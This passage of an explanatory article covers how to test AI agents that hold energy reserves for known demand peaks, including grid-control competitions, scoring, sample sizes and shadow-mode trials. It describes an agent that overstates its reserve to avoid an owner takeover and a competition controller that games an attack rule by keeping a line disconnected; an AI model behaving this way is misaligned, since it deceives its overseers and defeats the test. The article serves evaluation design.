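| Original: expected need of 70 MWh, standard deviation of 15, no recharging | 89 MWh |
| Standard deviation of 5 MWh | 76 MWh |
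| Afternoon price doubles to $100 | 83 MWh |
| Owner asks for more profit today, but prices stay the same | 89 MWh |
| Two hours left to recharge cheaply, at 25 MWh an hour | 39 MWh |
| Energy worth no more in the evening than in the afternoon | 0 MWh |

An agent that always holds 89 MWh would look perfect in the original version and be wrong in four of the other five. The two kinds of pressure to sell need separate versions because a higher price is a good reason to sell a little more, while a request for more profit doesn't change what the energy is worth.

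The length of the warning determines how much the agent could have prepared. If the battery holds 20 MWh when the warning arrives, it needs almost three hours of charging to reach 89 MWh. An agent with three hours' notice can get there, but one with an hour's notice can reach only 45 MWh, and the tester shouldn't blame it for the shortfall. Forecasts can also be biased. If every forecast is a fifth too low, the agent should notice after a few peaks and start to hold more energy in reserve.

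Six factors with two settings each make 64 combinations, or 19,200 runs at 300 runs per combination. That is practical for a small controller in a fast simulator but expensive for a language model that makes thousands of decisions per run. Changing one factor at a time takes only seven versions but misses problems that appear only when factors combine, so the tester should add a few of the most worrying combinations, such as short notice with pressure for profit.

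### What to measure

The lowest margin during a run shows how close the agent came to trouble, even if nothing went wrong. For a stock, the margin has to look ahead:

projected margin = stock now + refill still possible − need still to come.

A battery that holds 60 MWh and has one hour left to charge at 25 MWh an hour can reach 85 MWh. If the expected need is 70 MWh, its projected margin is 15 MWh. The right margin is 19 MWh, for a total reserve of 89 MWh, so the agent is 4 MWh short. A test that recorded only the battery's 100 MW of output would not detect this shortfall.

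The tester should record the total shortfall, the shortfall in the worst hour and the number of peaks affected, since one large shortage may do more harm than several small ones. The tester should also record, separately, the value lost by holding too much. EnterpriseArena, the simulated lender, hardly penalises excess cash, so its scores can't show when an agent holds too much.

Regret combines both errors in one number. The tester can measure it against a planner with perfect foresight or against the best policy that uses only what the agent could know. The table shows both measurements for the original battery example.

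| Held | Average total value | Regret against perfect foresight | Regret against the best available policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 MWh | $33,508 | $2,940 | $1,680 |
| 89 MWh | $35,184 | $1,260 | $0 |
| 100 MWh | $34,936 | $1,510 | $250 |

A planner who knew each evening's need in advance would hold exactly that much and earn about $36,440 on average. The best possible agent can't know the need in the afternoon, so it earns $1,260 less, which is what a perfect forecast would be worth. Regret against the best available policy measures the agent's own mistakes, but that policy can be hard to calculate in a complicated simulation. The result with perfect foresight is usually easier to calculate, so a tester may have to use it and also compare the agent with a good fixed rule.

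An owner may also rely on the agent to tell them when a reserve is low. At set times, the tester can ask the agent how much is left, how much of that is already promised, and how likely the reserve is to last through the peak. The simulator's records show whether the first two answers are right. Checking the probabilities takes many peaks. Across 100 peaks for which the agent gives a 90% chance, the reserve should last through about 90.

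An agent that misreports its reserve may have made an honest mistake. To check, the tester can run the same season twice, once with no consequences for reporting a low reserve and once with a rule that the owner takes over if the agent reports one. If the agent makes the same errors in both runs, it is probably measuring the reserve incorrectly. If it overstates the reserve only when an accurate report would make it lose control, the problem is more serious. The tester should also record whether the agent gives a warning without being asked, and how early.

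### How many runs are enough?

Suppose an agent fails in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

An agent with no failures in 300 runs may still fail about 1% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Whether 1% is acceptable depends on how often the agent faces a peak. At that rate, a reservoir with one dry season a year would fail about once a century, while a group of 500 batteries that each face a peak every week would have five failures a week.

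The runs also have to include enough severe peaks. If one year in ten has a severe peak, 300 random years contain only about 30 of them. Even if the agent gets through all 30 without failing, it could still fail at almost 10% of severe peaks. The tester can instead simulate 300 severe peaks, then weight the results by how often such peaks really occur.

Repeated runs aren't always independent. If 300 runs reuse the weather of ten past winters, they provide little evidence of how an agent would handle a winter colder than all ten. To compare two agents, the tester should give them the same simulated seasons, so that neither benefits from milder weather.

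### Learning to Run a Power Network

The best-known public tests of grid-control agents are the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, which the French grid operator RTE started in 2019. An agent runs a simulated grid in five-minute steps, typically for a week, while demand changes and power lines fail. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) explains that most entries focus on switching lines and rearranging connections inside substations. These actions redirect power away from overloaded lines, so the competitions mainly test how well an agent uses capacity from moment to moment.

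The 2022 edition added seven batteries. According to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2022), the edition's score counted energy losses, the cost of the agent's actions and the cost of any blackout. None of these rewards energy left in the batteries, so an agent could finish the week with every battery empty and lose no points.

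The 2021 edition comes closest to testing whether agents give truthful warnings. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes how agents could send an alarm to a simulated human operator when they expected to lose control. Each alarm used one unit of the operator's attention. An agent could save up to three units and gained 1.5 a day, so after using them all it had to wait 16 hours to send another alarm.

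An alarm counted only if the blackout followed 10 to 60 minutes later, and 35 minutes was ideal. A valid alarm earned up to 100 points, and an agent that had a blackout without one lost 200. Finishing the week without a blackout earned the full 100. Alarms made up 30% of the total score and operating costs the other 70%.

The two best agents each got through 16 of the 24 test weeks. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight failures and the runner-up before four. The attention budget was itself a reserve, and the runner-up managed it less well, running too low to send another alarm 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the winner. In one January week, the runner-up sent an alarm more than an hour before the blackout, too early to count, and could not send another.

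A tester should read warning scores together with how often the agent fails, because failures are easier to predict when the agent does nothing to prevent them. Marot and colleagues gave the same simple alarm rule to an agent that did nothing and to one that tried to fix problems. Both agents failed in all 24 scenarios, but the rule gave a valid alarm 14 times for the passive agent and 10 times for the active one. An improved rule raised these numbers to 21 and 13.

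In the 2023 competition, agents had to raise an alert if they might not cope with a line failure in the next hour. These alerts probably decided the winner. Artelys's *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) reports that the company's own agent won with 64.96 points to the runner-up's 64.11. The runner-up did slightly better on operating costs and much better on the use of renewable energy, but scored 49 for its alerts, compared with 61 for Artelys's agent.

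The 2026 edition shows how a high score can mislead. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that completed 189 of the 208 final scenarios. The competition simulated attacks on power lines, but its rules cancelled an attack if any line exposed to attack in that region was already out of service, so the controller deliberately kept one such line disconnected in each region. On a real grid, this would reduce spare capacity and would not stop a storm from bringing down another line. Krame Kadurha and colleagues say openly that the method depends on this rule. A tester can catch such tricks by changing the rule and rerunning the agent.

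Agents in that edition knew when each line's next scheduled outage would start, and received an hour's forecast of demand and renewable output. A scheduled outage resembles a known peak, since both reduce the margin at a time the agent can foresee. But the score combines operating costs with the use of renewable energy, so preparation raises the score only if it lowers those costs or increases that use.

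### RL2Grid and PowerZooJax

*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) turns the simulator behind the competitions into a standard set of 39 tasks. The main measure is the share of a simulated month that the grid keeps running. The reward also counts overloaded lines and costs. Some grids have batteries and announced maintenance, most of what a test of reserves would need.

Marchesini and colleagues report the spare capacity on power lines as a diagnostic, and find that successful agents tend to keep more of it. This measures the present margin and isn't tied to a later peak. The standard learning methods they tested also rarely lasted long enough to face one. On a grid of 118 substations with maintenance, random failures and batteries, the best method lasted 28% of the month on average, even with help from rules based on operators' practice. That is about eight days, so an agent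 using it would seldom reach a peak in the third week.

One of the five tasks in *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores how an agent handles reserves. The agent decides which of 54 power stations to run over 24 hours, and the test separately records when the running stations' spare capacity falls below 5% of demand.

| Controller | Cost per day | Reserve too small | Lines overloaded |
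|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trained only to cut costs | £1.58 million | 7% of evaluations | 36% |
| Agent also penalised for violations | £3.50 million | 0% | 6% |

A single score based on cost would have put the first agent far ahead. But the 5% requirement depends on current demand, so an agent can meet it all afternoon and still have too few stations ready for the evening. The agent's demand forecast also covers only the next two hours.

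Each result comes from five trained agents, each tested for 50 simulated days. With no reserve shortfall in 250 days, the true daily shortfall rate could still be about 1.2%. The small number of agents is a bigger limitation. If one training run in three produced an agent that neglects the reserve, a sample of five would include no such agent 13% of the time.

In the tasks with batteries, Pan and colleagues add a penalty if the final charge differs from a target. This discourages the agent from emptying the battery at the end of the day, but the penalty is as large for too much charge as for too little.

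None of these tests scores a reserve held for a known peak, but a researcher could adapt them. RL2Grid already has batteries and announced events, but its simulated month would need a cold evening that the agent is told about days ahead, little chance to recharge just before it, and a value for energy left afterwards. The score could include the battery charge when the cold begins and any shortfall before it ends.

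### From simulation to operation

Agents often do worse outside the simulator they were trained in. The 2023 competition measured this by moving agents to a more realistic simulator. Artelys's agent dropped from 66.24 points to 61.74, and retraining raised its score to 63.29, recovering about a third of the loss. But both simulators used an invented grid, so the loss on a real one could be larger.

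In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, Lademann and colleagues (2026) studied a trained agent controlling a research factory's heating network, which includes heat storage. The agent ran the network stably but performed much worse than in simulation. One difficulty was knowing how much heat was stored, because the water forms layers of different temperatures and each store has only three sensors. An agent trained with an exact state of charge may misjudge its reserve when it relies on such readings, so a test should include sensor errors.

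The factory also had a safeguard that returned control to the old rule-based system whenever the temperature left its permitted range. Such a safeguard can hide the agent's mistakes in a test, because the shortages it prevents don't appear in the agent's record. The tester should count each takeover as a failure of the agent, or at least report how often takeovers happened.

Evidence from real systems is scarce. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling control, cites an earlier survey that found only 11% of studies of trained agents had used them in real buildings. Some of those trials went well. In one, an agent kept a building's temperatures closer to their targets over a two-month cooling season than the best rule-based controller did, without using more energy.

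### Trial running

Before an agent takes control, it can run in shadow mode alongside the people or software already doing the job. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines shadow mode as a test in which the agent receives live data and records what it would have done, while the existing controller still makes the decisions. *LC-Opt* (2025) proposes this for an agent that cools a data centre, followed by supervised control of a small, non-critical part of the system.

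Shadow mode is a weaker test when the agent manages a stock, because the agent's proposals don't change how much is left. Suppose a battery is full at 100 MWh, and the agent proposes selling 10 MWh at two, three, four and five o'clock. The human operator sells nothing, so the battery is still full each time. Each sale alone would leave 90 MWh, enough for the evening, but all four would leave only 60 MWh. The record can't show whether the agent would have stopped after the first sale.

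The tester can solve this with a simulated battery that follows the agent's decisions but uses the real prices and demand. The agent then sees 90 MWh at three o'clock instead of 100. This works as long as the battery is too small for its sales to affect the market. For a large reservoir or a fleet of batteries, the tester also has to estimate how prices and other operators would have responded.

Another approach is to have the agent advise human operators, who keep full control. The Dutch grid operator TenneT does this with GridOptions, which suggests ways to rearrange the network. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes it as one of the first AI decision-support tools in a grid control room and recommends introducing such tools step by step. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), GridOptions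 covers only eight substations and is fast enough only for day-ahead planning. It advises on power lines, so it provides no direct evidence about stored reserves.

In a trial with a stored reserve, the operators should write down their own choice before they see the agent's. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether they agreed with the agent or followed it. When they overrule the agent, the tester should record their reason, because the operators may know about a broken pump or a promised delivery that is missing from the agent's data.

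Even a long trial may include few severe peaks. By the earlier calculation, one winter peak without a failure is consistent with a failure rate of up to 95%. The tester can add cases by replaying past emergencies, such as the Texas evening of 6 September 2023, giving the agent only the information that was available at each moment. If the agent does well, the owner can let it control 5 MWh of the battery while the operators control the other 95 MWh. The owner can increase the agent's share after it has handled some real peaks.
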